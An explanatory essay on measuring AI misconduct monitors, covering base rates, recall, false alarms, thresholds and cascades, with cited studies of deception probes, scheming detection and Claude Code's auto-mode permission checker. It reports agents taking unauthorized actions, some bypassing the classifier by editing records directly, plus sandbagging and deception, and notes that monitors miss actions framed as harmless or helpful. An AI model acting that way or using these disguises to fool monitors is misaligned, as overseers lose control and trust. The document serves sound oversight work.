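The most direct evidence on synthetic training data comes from Storf and colleagues, who chose their judges' prompts using synthetic scheming and then tested the judges on agents in sandboxes. They measured average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, on which a perfect monitor would score 1 and random guessing 0.1. The best monitors chosen with each of two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866, while a monitor tuned on 1,000 sandbox transcripts scored 0.81. Tuning on synthetic data therefore didn't visibly hurt performance, although the tuning on sandbox data was less extensive. Rewriting the best prompts further generally didn't improve results in the sandboxes and sometimes made them worse.

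This is encouraging for a builder choosing between monitors. It is weaker evidence that a monitor's recall will be the same on real data, because the best monitor on synthetic data can also be the best on real data while catching a much smaller share of the misbehavior there.

The monitors' successes and failures suggest that recall would fall if an agent schemed on its own account, rather than on request as in these tests. The monitors often caught schemes through clumsy clues, such as needless helper functions or a comment about keeping a change "subtle". They tended to miss agents that openly disclosed a suspicious action but described it as harmless, had a plausible technical reason for it, or made it look like excessive helpfulness. An agent scheming on its own account would have every reason to use these disguises more often.

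Filtering can hide this weakness. Suppose a builder generates 1,000 scheming transcripts, and the monitor would miss 300 of them. Before testing the monitor, the builder has another model discard any transcript in which it finds no scheming. If that model has similar blind spots and discards 200 of the 300, measured recall will be 700/800, or 88%, instead of 70%. Storf and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the filter which attack the agent had been instructed to carry out, so that it only had to confirm the attack.

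Probes can fail badly when the type of deception changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception by a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, even though it could use only the 100 directions along which the activations varied most in the role-play data. So the activations contained the necessary information, but the first probe had learned features specific to role-play.

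Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model which of the 100 directions seemed likely to matter outside role-play, and retrained the probe on the 19 it rated highest. The probe's AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This is a partial remedy at best, and they tried it on only one model and one training set.

People trying to misuse a model can also adapt to the monitor by rephrasing a request until it gets through. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. Recall measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore tends to overestimate recall against a persistent attacker.

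### Unfamiliar innocent cases

Kramár and colleagues deliberately trained and validated probes only on short texts. One common type of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, then raised too many alarms on long texts. In their final test, they measured the false positive rate separately for four kinds of innocent traffic, including random long conversations and harmless requests that resemble attacks, and the miss rate for five kinds of attack. Separate figures are much more useful to an operator than a single average, because each operator has a different mix of traffic.

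A small amount of unfamiliar traffic can badly distort the estimated base rate. Suppose that 2% of innocent transcripts come from a new kind of coding job and that the monitor in the running example flags 40% of them. The overall false positive rate rises from 5% to 5.7%. This barely affects precision, but an operator who still assumed a 5% false positive rate would estimate a base rate of 0.9%, nine times the true one.

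Monitors with very low false positive rates are even more sensitive to changes in innocent traffic. Suppose a builder has met the 0.09% limit needed for half the alarms to be real, and the monitor flags 5% of the new coding jobs. Those jobs would add 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, more than doubling the number of false alarms. A test set can't establish a false positive rate of 0.09% unless it contains the uncommon innocent cases in roughly their real proportions.

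### A different mix of misconduct

A monitor's recall is an average over the kinds of misconduct in its test set. Suppose 90% of the bad test transcripts are reward hacking and 10% are sabotage, and the monitor catches 95% of the reward hacking and 45% of the sabotage. Its overall recall is 90%. Recall can fall in deployment even if each kind of misconduct looks exactly as it did in the test. It falls to 70% if half the misconduct is sabotage, and to 50% if 90% is.

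The differences between kinds can be larger than that. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a generic deception probe by telling a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. On ten datasets of deceptive answers, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It was highest on a dataset in which the model was instructed to lie, and lowest on one in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, where honest answers usually scored higher than lies.

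When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They also tried probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or dishonesty under pressure. Picking the best of these for each dataset gave an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the generic probe and 0.721 for the best all-purpose one. The 0.797 is inflated because they picked the probes after seeing the results. They conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and deploy matching probes. Even an operator who keeps a single monitor should ask for its recall on each kind of misconduct.

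### Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous tasks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or code branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but was deliberately vague about which items to touch, how widely to act or how much risk to accept.

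The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), whereas Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate on real traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". Ambiguous requests are hard to classify, like patients near the cut-off of a diagnostic test.

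Their percentages imply that 142 actions were unauthorized. The classifier blocked 27 of these and approved 64. The other 51 never reached it because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking. For example, when the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying records directly. If the builder's test contains only actions that reach the classifier, its recall will not account for misconduct that bypasses the classifier.

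Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of unauthorized actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. None of the three blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues then examined what made the actions unauthorized. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Stronger models did not consistently help.

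Much of the 81% therefore probably reflects a benchmark that counts actions as misconduct under rules the monitor had no way of knowing, so the figure doesn't simply measure how well auto mode recognizes misconduct. The same thing can happen in a company whose policies are written somewhere the monitor doesn't read.

The false positive rate in the experiment also depended heavily on the innocent cases. Codex's checker blocked 10% of authorized actions on the ambiguous tasks but only 0.7% on a set of banking and messaging tasks. For Claude Code, the figures were 37% and 12%.

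### Comparing the scores

An operator can start checking for such changes without labeling anything. Let p₁(s) be the distribution of scores for misconduct in the builder's test and p₀(s) the distribution for innocent cases. Under label shift, the scores in the traffic must follow a mixture of the two:

q(s) = π·p₁(s) + (1 − π)·p₀(s)

The operator tries every base rate π from 0 to 1, finds the mixture closest to the observed scores, and checks whether it still fits badly. A binary alarm isn't enough for this check because any flag rate between 5% and 90% fits some base rate, so the operator needs at least three score bands.

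Suppose the monitor's alarms fall into the upper and lower bands described earlier, and the operator observes the numbers in the last column.

| Score band | Share of misconduct in test | Share of innocent cases in test | Expected per million if π = 0.1% | Expected per million if π = 1.35% | Observed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper alarms | 50% | 0.1% | 1,499 | 7,751 | 1,500 |
| Lower alarms | 40% | 4.9% | 49,351 | 53,749 | 60,000 |
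| No alarm | 10% | 95% | 949,150 | 938,500 | 938,500 |

A base rate of 0.1% explains the upper band but leaves more than 10,000 of the lower-scoring alarms unexplained. A base rate of 1.35% gives the right total number of alarms but puts about five times too many in the upper band. No other mixture fits either, so something besides the base rate seems to have changed. The most likely explanation is a new kind of innocent transcript with moderately high scores, but an increase in subtle misconduct could produce the same pattern.

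With a million transcripts, even a trivial misfit will be statistically significant, so the operator should compare the size of the misfit with the uncertainty in the builder's test. If that test had only 500 innocent transcripts, the 4.9% in the lower band has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the misfit in the table could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 innocent transcripts, the same misfit would be about five standard errors.

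This check can't detect new innocent cases that score the way misconduct does. They look exactly like a rise in the base rate.

### Negative and unstable estimates

A negative base-rate estimate is an even simpler warning. If the monitor flags 4% of traffic, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −1.2%. When misconduct is rare, this means the false positive rate in the traffic is below the 5% the operator assumed. The lower rate improves precision, but it also suggests that the innocent test cases weren't typical.

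The operator has to allow for chance here too. With 500 innocent test cases and a true base rate of 0.1%, the estimate would be negative nearly half the time even if only the base rate had changed. With 10,000 such cases, an estimate of −1.2% would be more than four standard errors below zero.

Under label shift, the estimate should also be about the same whichever threshold the operator uses to compute it. But in the table above, counting all alarms gives 1.35% and counting only the upper ones gives 0.1%. A sudden jump in the estimate is also suspect, since a change in innocent work can cause one. A stable, positive estimate doesn't prove the error rates are right, because an error that stays the same every day also gives a stable estimate.

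### Why unlabeled traffic can't reveal a fall in recall

The number of real alarms depends on the base rate times recall, π·r, so the operator can't use that number alone to tell a change in recall from a change in the base rate. With 1,000 bad transcripts a day and 90% recall, the monitor raises 900 real alarms and misses 100 bad transcripts. With 2,000 bad transcripts and 45% recall, it also raises 900 real alarms but misses 1,100. The daily totals, including false alarms, would be 50,850 and 50,800, and this difference of 50 is well within the roughly 220 by which chance alone moves the total.

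Using the full scores doesn't solve this, because the operator observes only their overall distribution q(s). If misconduct no longer scores as it did in the test, many combinations of a base rate and a new score distribution for misconduct produce the same q(s). In the extreme case, misconduct has the same score distribution as innocent work, and q(s) stays the same however common misconduct becomes.

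Even if the operator knew that the base rate was still 0.1%, a fall in recall from 90% to zero would lower the flag rate only from 5.085% to 4.995%. A drop in the false positive rate from 5.0% to 4.9% would lower it slightly more. The monitor could therefore stop catching any misbehavior while the number of alarms still looked normal.

### Labeling a sample of alarms

The false positive rate is much easier to check, because false alarms are plentiful. The operator draws a random sample of alarms and has people label them. The false positive rate in the traffic is then

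f = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

When misconduct is rare, the denominator is close enough to 1 to ignore. If reviewers find 9 real cases among 500 alarms, precision is 1.8% and f is 5.0%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, compared with almost 1 point in the builder's test on 500 innocent transcripts. The error is so much smaller because the operator already knows the flag rate from a million transcripts and needs the labels only to subtract the few real alarms.

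Labeling a sample of alarms also measures precision directly, without assuming label shift or knowing the base rate. An operator who can label a few hundred alarms should trust the result over any precision calculated from a benchmark. Sampling alarms from each kind of traffic separately will show where the false alarms come from, and reading the false alarms will often show why they occur.

The method depends on accurate labels. If reviewers dismiss subtle misconduct as innocent, the measured precision will be too low. A sample of alarms also cannot be used to measure recall, because every missed case is among the transcripts that raised no alarm.

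### Testing on natural incidents

To check recall, the operator needs real incidents of misconduct. A handful can be enough to show that the builder's figure is wrong. If recall were 90%, the chance that the monitor would catch four or fewer of ten independent incidents would be about 1 in 7,000. Confirming the figure is much harder. At 95% confidence, a monitor that catches all ten could still have a recall as low as 74%, and one that catches three of three could have a recall as low as 37%.

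An operator with no incidents of its own can use incidents from elsewhere, such as the 103 transcripts in MALT in which a model cheated without being asked. The operator can use these to test whether a monitor tuned on requested misconduct also catches spontaneous misconduct, but not to find out how well it will do on the operator's own agents, whose tasks and habits may be different.

The operator's own incidents are more relevant, but the ones the monitor found can't test its recall, because it will catch them again. Incidents found through customer complaints, code reviews or investigations of damage avoid that problem, but they still overrepresent misconduct that is easy to notice. If such misconduct is also easier for the monitor to catch, its recall will be higher on known incidents than on all misconduct, so a poor result is more trustworthy than a good one.

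## Setting the alarm threshold

If label shift holds and the operator keeps the builder's threshold, the monitor in the running example still has 90% recall in deployment, but its precision is only 1.8%. The operator can raise the threshold until most alarms are real, but then the monitor misses more misconduct. The threshold therefore determines whether rarer misconduct lowers precision or recall.

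### How much recall a higher threshold costs

The builder's test gives recall at only one false positive rate. Estimating it at other rates requires an assumption about the distribution of scores. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) describes a typical one, that some rescaling turns the scores into two normal distributions, one for each class. Suppose also that the two distributions are equally wide. Innocent scores then have a mean of 0, misconduct scores have a mean of d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold t,

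false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A false positive rate of 5% puts t at 1.64, and 90% recall at that threshold requires d = 2.93. The rest follows from those two numbers. The table gives daily counts for a million transcripts, 1,000 of them bad.

| False positive rate | Recall | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed detections | Precision |
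|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 900 | 49,950 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 726 | 9,990 | 274 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 435 | 999 | 565 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 214 | 100 | 786 | 68% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.03%, and at that rate recall is 31%. This is lower than the 0.09% limit calculated earlier because that calculation assumed recall would stay at 90%. To match the 95% precision of the balanced test, the monitor would catch 55 bad transcripts a day and miss 945.

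Real monitors follow this model only roughly. In the model, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), so a reader can calculate the recall at any false positive rate from a published AUC and compare it with the measured recall. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in their data. One detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, had an AUC of 0.936 and caught 68% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.5%, the same recall the model predicts from that AUC.

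It is less accurate for a monitor that Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used to predict whether a language model would refuse a request. The monitor's AUC of 0.935 implies a recall of 57% at a false positive rate of 2.4%, but the actual recall was 72%. Recall can also be lower than the AUC implies. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some detectors had a high AUC for a family of attacks but caught few of them at a strict threshold. The bottom rows of the table are therefore an illustration, and an operator needs to measure recall at those thresholds.

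### Judges that answer only yes or no

A judge that gives only a verdict has no score to threshold, but changing its prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. Yang and colleagues compared 22 language models as judges on AutoMonitor-Bench and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). They also tried different prompts on the same models, and the table compares a prompt that asks for a bare verdict with one that also asks the judge to quote its evidence. The last column gives the separation d that each pair of error rates implies under the normal model; d is 2.93 in the running example.

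| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 0.8 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 0.8 → 1.2 |

Asking the first three judges for evidence worked like lowering their alarm threshold. They missed less misbehavior but flagged more innocent responses, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Yang and colleagues suspect that asking for evidence encourages judges to read too much into innocent text. They conclude that prompting mainly moves a judge along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Qwen3-14B is an exception because it improved on both.

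Fine-tuning could also shift the trade-off between misses and false alarms. After training on examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a small Qwen model missed little misbehavior in almost every category but wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses.

All these false alarm rates are far too high for rare misconduct. With the bare-verdict prompt and a base rate of 0.1%, Gemini-2.5-Flash would raise about 420 false alarms for every true one. The benchmark's cases are deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be lower. But if the monitor gives only a yes or no, the operator can't raise the threshold and measure how much recall remains.

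### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA and a missed case costs C_miss, and let s′ be a transcript's probability of misconduct after prior correction. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − s′)·C_FA, because the alarm is wasted if the transcript is innocent. Staying silent has an expected cost of s′·C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

s′ / (1 − s′) > C_FA / C_miss

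The operator should flag a transcript when its corrected odds of misconduct exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any transcript with more than a 1% chance of misconduct.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the corrected odds are the odds on balanced data divided by 999. The rule for a score s from balanced training is therefore to flag if

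s / (1 − s) > 999 × C_FA / C_miss

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 and the best cut-off is 0.5, the same as on the balanced data. An operator who would accept 999 needless reviews to avoid one miss is therefore right to leave the cut-off at 0.5. For an operator who considers the two errors equally bad, the right cut-off is 0.999.

The next table applies the rule to the normal model. The last column compares the total loss from errors with the lower of the losses from two policies that need no monitor, flagging nothing and flagging everything.

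| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cut-off on balanced scores | False positive rate | Recall | Alarms per day | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.007% | 18% | 250 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.12% | 46% | 1,650 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.909 | 1.2% | 75% | 13,000 | 63% |
| 999 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 93% | 72,600 | 86% |

The builder's threshold, which has a 5% false positive rate, would be the best if a miss were about 590 times as bad as a false alarm.

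Drummond and Holte, in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, made a similar calculation for normal distributions. They took a classifier that removes 80% of the harm from errors when the classes are equally common. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, that reduction falls to about half when innocent cases outnumber the others by 10 to 1, and to about a quarter at 50 to 1. They concluded that a classifier can do little when missing a rare event causes little harm, and that its users have to tolerate many false alarms when a miss is very harmful. Because the two distributions overlap, it is hard to have both rare alarms and few misses. A better monitor, with a larger d, would reduce the problem.

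Elkan warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. Reviewing a real alarm takes time too, so the cost of a miss is the damage that an alarm would have prevented minus the cost of the review. If a review costs $5 and an alarm prevents $1,000 of damage, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is 199 instead of 200, which hardly matters. If the alarm prevents only $10 of damage, the ratio is 1 instead of 2.

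The harm from a wrong decision also varies between cases. In Elkan's example, a bank is right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because so much money is at stake. By the same reasoning, the alarm threshold should be lower for an agent that can change a company's live database than for one that drafts the company's newsletters.

The cost rule is hard to apply because few operators could say whether an undetected act of sabotage is 100 or 999 times as bad as a wasted review. Using 999 instead of 100 raises the number of alarms from 13,000 a day to almost 73,000. At five minutes per alarm, the larger number would occupy about 750 full-time reviewers.

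### Choosing a threshold from a review budget

Most operators start from the number of alarms they can review. An operator with about five full-time reviewers can check 500 alarms a day, so it reviews the 500 highest-scoring transcripts each day. This requires no estimate of costs, the base rate or the false positive rate. In the normal model, 279 of the 500 would be misconduct, for a precision of 56% and a recall of 28%.

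The disadvantage of a fixed budget shows when the base rate changes. The table compares a fixed budget with the cost rule, assuming that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate | Bad transcripts per day | Caught with 500 reviews | Caught under the cost rule | Alarms under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 35 | 46 | 1,240 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 279 | 751 | 13,000 |
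| 1% | 10,000 | 498 | 9,288 | 80,700 |

When misconduct becomes more common, the cost rule lowers the threshold, because each suspicious transcript is now more likely to be bad. A fixed budget raises it, because there are more bad transcripts but still only 500 review slots. With that budget and a base rate of 1%, nearly every alarm is real, but reviewers never examine 95% of the misconduct. Very high precision under a fixed budget may therefore be a sign that the budget is too small.

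An operator can also use the cost rule to check whether a review budget is reasonable. At a base rate of 0.1%, a transcript that just misses the top 500 has about a 29% chance of being misconduct. Declining to review it makes sense only if a miss is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks misses are far worse than that should pay for more reviews or put a cheaper automatic check between the monitor and the reviewers.

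A third option is to limit the false positive rate. Gao does this, choosing the threshold with the highest recall among those that stay within the limit. Unlike a budget of 500 reviews, this limit lets the number of alarms rise with the amount of misconduct, but the operator has to know the false positive rate at each threshold.

### Certifying a very small false positive rate

Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on n innocent test cases. If its true false positive rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

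(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is nearly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Without it, surgeons might take a series of complication-free operations as proof that the complication never happens.

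Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 innocent cases without a false alarm. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. A monitor whose true rate is exactly 0.01% has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a false alarm. To have about a three-in-four chance, its true rate must be 0.001%. If the test allows one false alarm, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 47,000 cases.

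One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors shows how much uncertainty a perfect result can leave. It classified the full text of each session, caught 76% of the attacks, and flagged none of 825 innocent sessions. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be nearly 0.4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 100%. (The detector probably also benefited from wording that the benchmark's generator used differently in the two classes, which makes the result harder still to apply elsewhere.)

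Gao explains that an operator who sets the threshold at the highest score among n innocent cases can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3/n, whatever the distribution of the scores. For a limit of 5%, the exact minimum is 59 independent innocent cases. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% limit. The monitor in that test therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count its false positive rate of zero as a success.

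Too few innocent cases can also lower recall. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 innocent cases for setting the threshold, so to meet a 5% limit on false alarms, Gao had to set it at the highest of their scores. The best monitor then flagged only 0.7% of innocent test cases and caught 64% of the high-stakes requests. With more innocent cases, Gao could have certified a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more.

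None of these guarantees holds when the innocent traffic changes. In Gao's test on agents exposed to planted instructions, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. Tehabsim and colleagues set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary, curated instructions. On prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of innocent ones, depending on which language model the detector was monitoring.

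An operator should therefore set the threshold on local traffic, which is fairly easy once the monitor is running and people can label a sample of its alarms. Certifying a very low false-alarm rate before deployment is much harder, because every innocent case has to come from a test set.

### False alarms over a long session

A monitor that checks each action separately has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session. If it wrongly flags a share p of innocent actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent session of n actions is

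1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if p, the false-alarm rate per action, is only 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 actions is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. In a session of 264 commands, the median length of Li and colleagues' transcripts, it is 65%.

Errors within a session are unlikely to be independent. If a project has a harmless but odd-looking deployment script, a monitor that flags it once will probably flag it every time. As Gao points out, an operator who knows just the rate per action, p, can then conclude only that the rate per session of n actions lies between p and n·p. For 100 actions at 0.4%, the range is 0.4% to 40%. An operator can narrow this range by testing whole sessions, but not by testing more individual actions.

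The operator should record the highest score in each innocent session and use those scores to set the threshold. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of 100-action sessions requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 actions. Axelsson doubted that intrusion detectors could always reach that rate.

Recall over a session also grows, but only with the number of bad actions. If a monitor catches half of all bad actions and its errors are independent, it will catch a session with ten of them 99.9% of the time. If the session has only one, the monitor will catch that action half the time, however many innocent actions surround it. Longer sessions therefore add false alarms much more reliably than true ones.

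### What the AUC hides

Many papers summarize a monitor by its AUC, often written AUROC. In the normal model, the monitor in the running example has an AUC of 0.98, yet its recall is 21% at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and almost all of that range is irrelevant when misconduct is rare. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the range, so recall at those rates contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC.

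Three monitors with the same AUC of 0.98 can behave completely differently:

- The monitor in the running example catches 43% of misconduct at a false positive rate of 0.1%.
- A second monitor gives 96% of misconduct a higher score than any innocent case, and scores the other 4% as if it were innocent. It catches 96% at the same rate.
- A third gives 2% of innocent cases a higher score than any misconduct, and ranks everything else perfectly. It catches nothing.

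The monitor with the highest AUC can therefore be the wrong choice. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal monitor to do well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold certified for a 10% limit, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, a version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original, so this kind of training doesn't always help.

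One attempt to fix this problem is the logAUC, which *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses for very strong classifiers. It averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. The running example scores about 0.71 on this measure, which is more informative than 0.98. But the logAUC leaves out false positive rates below 0.1%, and when the base rate is 0.1%, the false positive rate has to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

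*CoT monitorability* (2026) argues for using the g-mean rather than the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. The g-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of innocent cases that the monitor clears. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing how easy different models are to monitor when some misbehave more often than others. In the running example, F1 falls from 0.92 on the test set to 0.03 in deployment, although the monitor hasn't changed. But the g-mean has much the same weakness as the AUC for choosing a monitor to deploy. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.09% without losing recall would raise precision in deployment from 1.8% to 50%, but would raise the g-mean only from 0.92 to 0.95.

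An operator needs the numbers behind these summaries, beginning with recall at several low false positive rates, such as 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Reports of precision should state the base rate they assume. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' actions and found that none varied the share of attacks. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at a base rate of 2% and 0.4% at a base rate of 0.1%.

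Precision also depends on which innocent sessions the evaluator used. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions and 39% of those designed to look suspicious. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only the suspicious-looking ones. Evaluators should therefore report the false positive rate for each group.

The evaluator should report the number of independent innocent cases and the uncertainty in each rate. A test with 500 innocent cases is too small to support a claim about recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, because 0.1% of 500 is half a case.

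## Filtering alarms in stages

Instead of raising the threshold to get rid of false alarms, the operator can leave it low and send every flagged transcript to a second monitor that is more accurate but too expensive to run on all the traffic. In this setup, which engineers call a cascade, a transcript counts as an alarm only if both monitors flag it.

In the running example, the first monitor raises 50,850 alarms a day, of which 900 are real. Suppose a second monitor reads only those transcripts and flags 90% of the misconduct and 5% of the innocent cases. That leaves 810 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so precision rises from 1.8% to 24%. Together, the two monitors have a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.25%. In the normal model, raising the first monitor's threshold to reach the same false positive rate would reduce recall to 55%. Adding the second monitor works better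 because it uses evidence that the first monitor's score doesn't include.

### Why precision rises

Each stage multiplies the odds of misconduct by its own likelihood ratio:

odds after both alarms = π / (1 − π) × r₁/f₁ × r₂/f₂

Here r₂ and f₂ are the second monitor's recall and false positive rate on the cases the first one flagged. In the example, the odds go from 1:999 to 18:999 and then to 324:999. A third monitor with the same rates would bring precision to 85%, but recall would fall to 73%.

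In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply staged filtering to automated tests that try to jailbreak a model. A low-compute scorer first looks for telltale phrases, but it also flags refusals that quote the harmful request. If 5% of attacks succeed, and the scorer catches 90% of those but also flags 30% of harmless replies, only 14% of its alarms are real. Adding a judge that confirms 85% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones raises precision to 57%.

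HIV testing programs have long chosen the number of stages by the base rate. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, the World Health Organization wanted at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct, so it asked for two consecutive positive tests where at least 5% of adults had HIV and three where fewer did. Since 2019 it has recommended three everywhere, according to *DETECTION OF NEW HIV CASES UNDER EPIDEMIC CONTROL*.

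The order of two stages affects the cost but not the final alarms, provided each monitor would give the same verdict either way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. For every dollar spent on the first stage, the second costs about 30 cents, compared with about three dollars if it ran on all traffic.

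A later version uses a probe as the first stage, which adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refuses 0.05% of all traffic. It therefore refuses at most about 0.05% of innocent exchanges, but most of its refusals could still be wrong. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get such help, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score and call the expensive language model only for cases between them. When misconduct is rare, the upper threshold must be extremely high, because even a score of 0.999 on balanced data corresponds to only a 50% chance of misconduct at a base rate of 0.1%.

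### The base rate at the second stage

The precision of the first stage is the base rate of the second. In the running example, the second monitor works at a base rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.1% in the traffic and 50% in a balanced training set. If it gives a transcript a score of 0.95, calibrated on balanced data, the corrected probability of misbehavior is about 25%. An operator who mistakenly corrected to the 0.1% base rate would get 1.9%.

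Even the right correction may not be enough, because the label shift assumption is unlikely to hold between stages. The innocent transcripts that reach the second monitor are the ones the first monitor flagged, so they're harder to classify than ordinary innocent transcripts. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the same point about medical tests, where the second test's error rates depend on the first test's result unless the two tests are independent.

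The builder should therefore calibrate the second monitor on a labeled sample of the first one's alarms. About 5,600 alarms would contain 100 real cases, whereas a random sample of traffic would need 100,000 transcripts to contain as many. Any change to the first stage makes this calibration out of date. If the operator in the running example raised the first threshold until it flagged 1% of innocent transcripts, the second monitor's base rate would rise from 1.8% to 6.8%.

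### Auto mode's published error rates

Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a cascade with published results for each stage. Fixed rules first allow edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. In its first stage, a language model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the model gets the same prompt again, but with a final instruction to reason before deciding. Reusing the prompt saves money because the system has already processed nearly all of it.

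Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, synthetic data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

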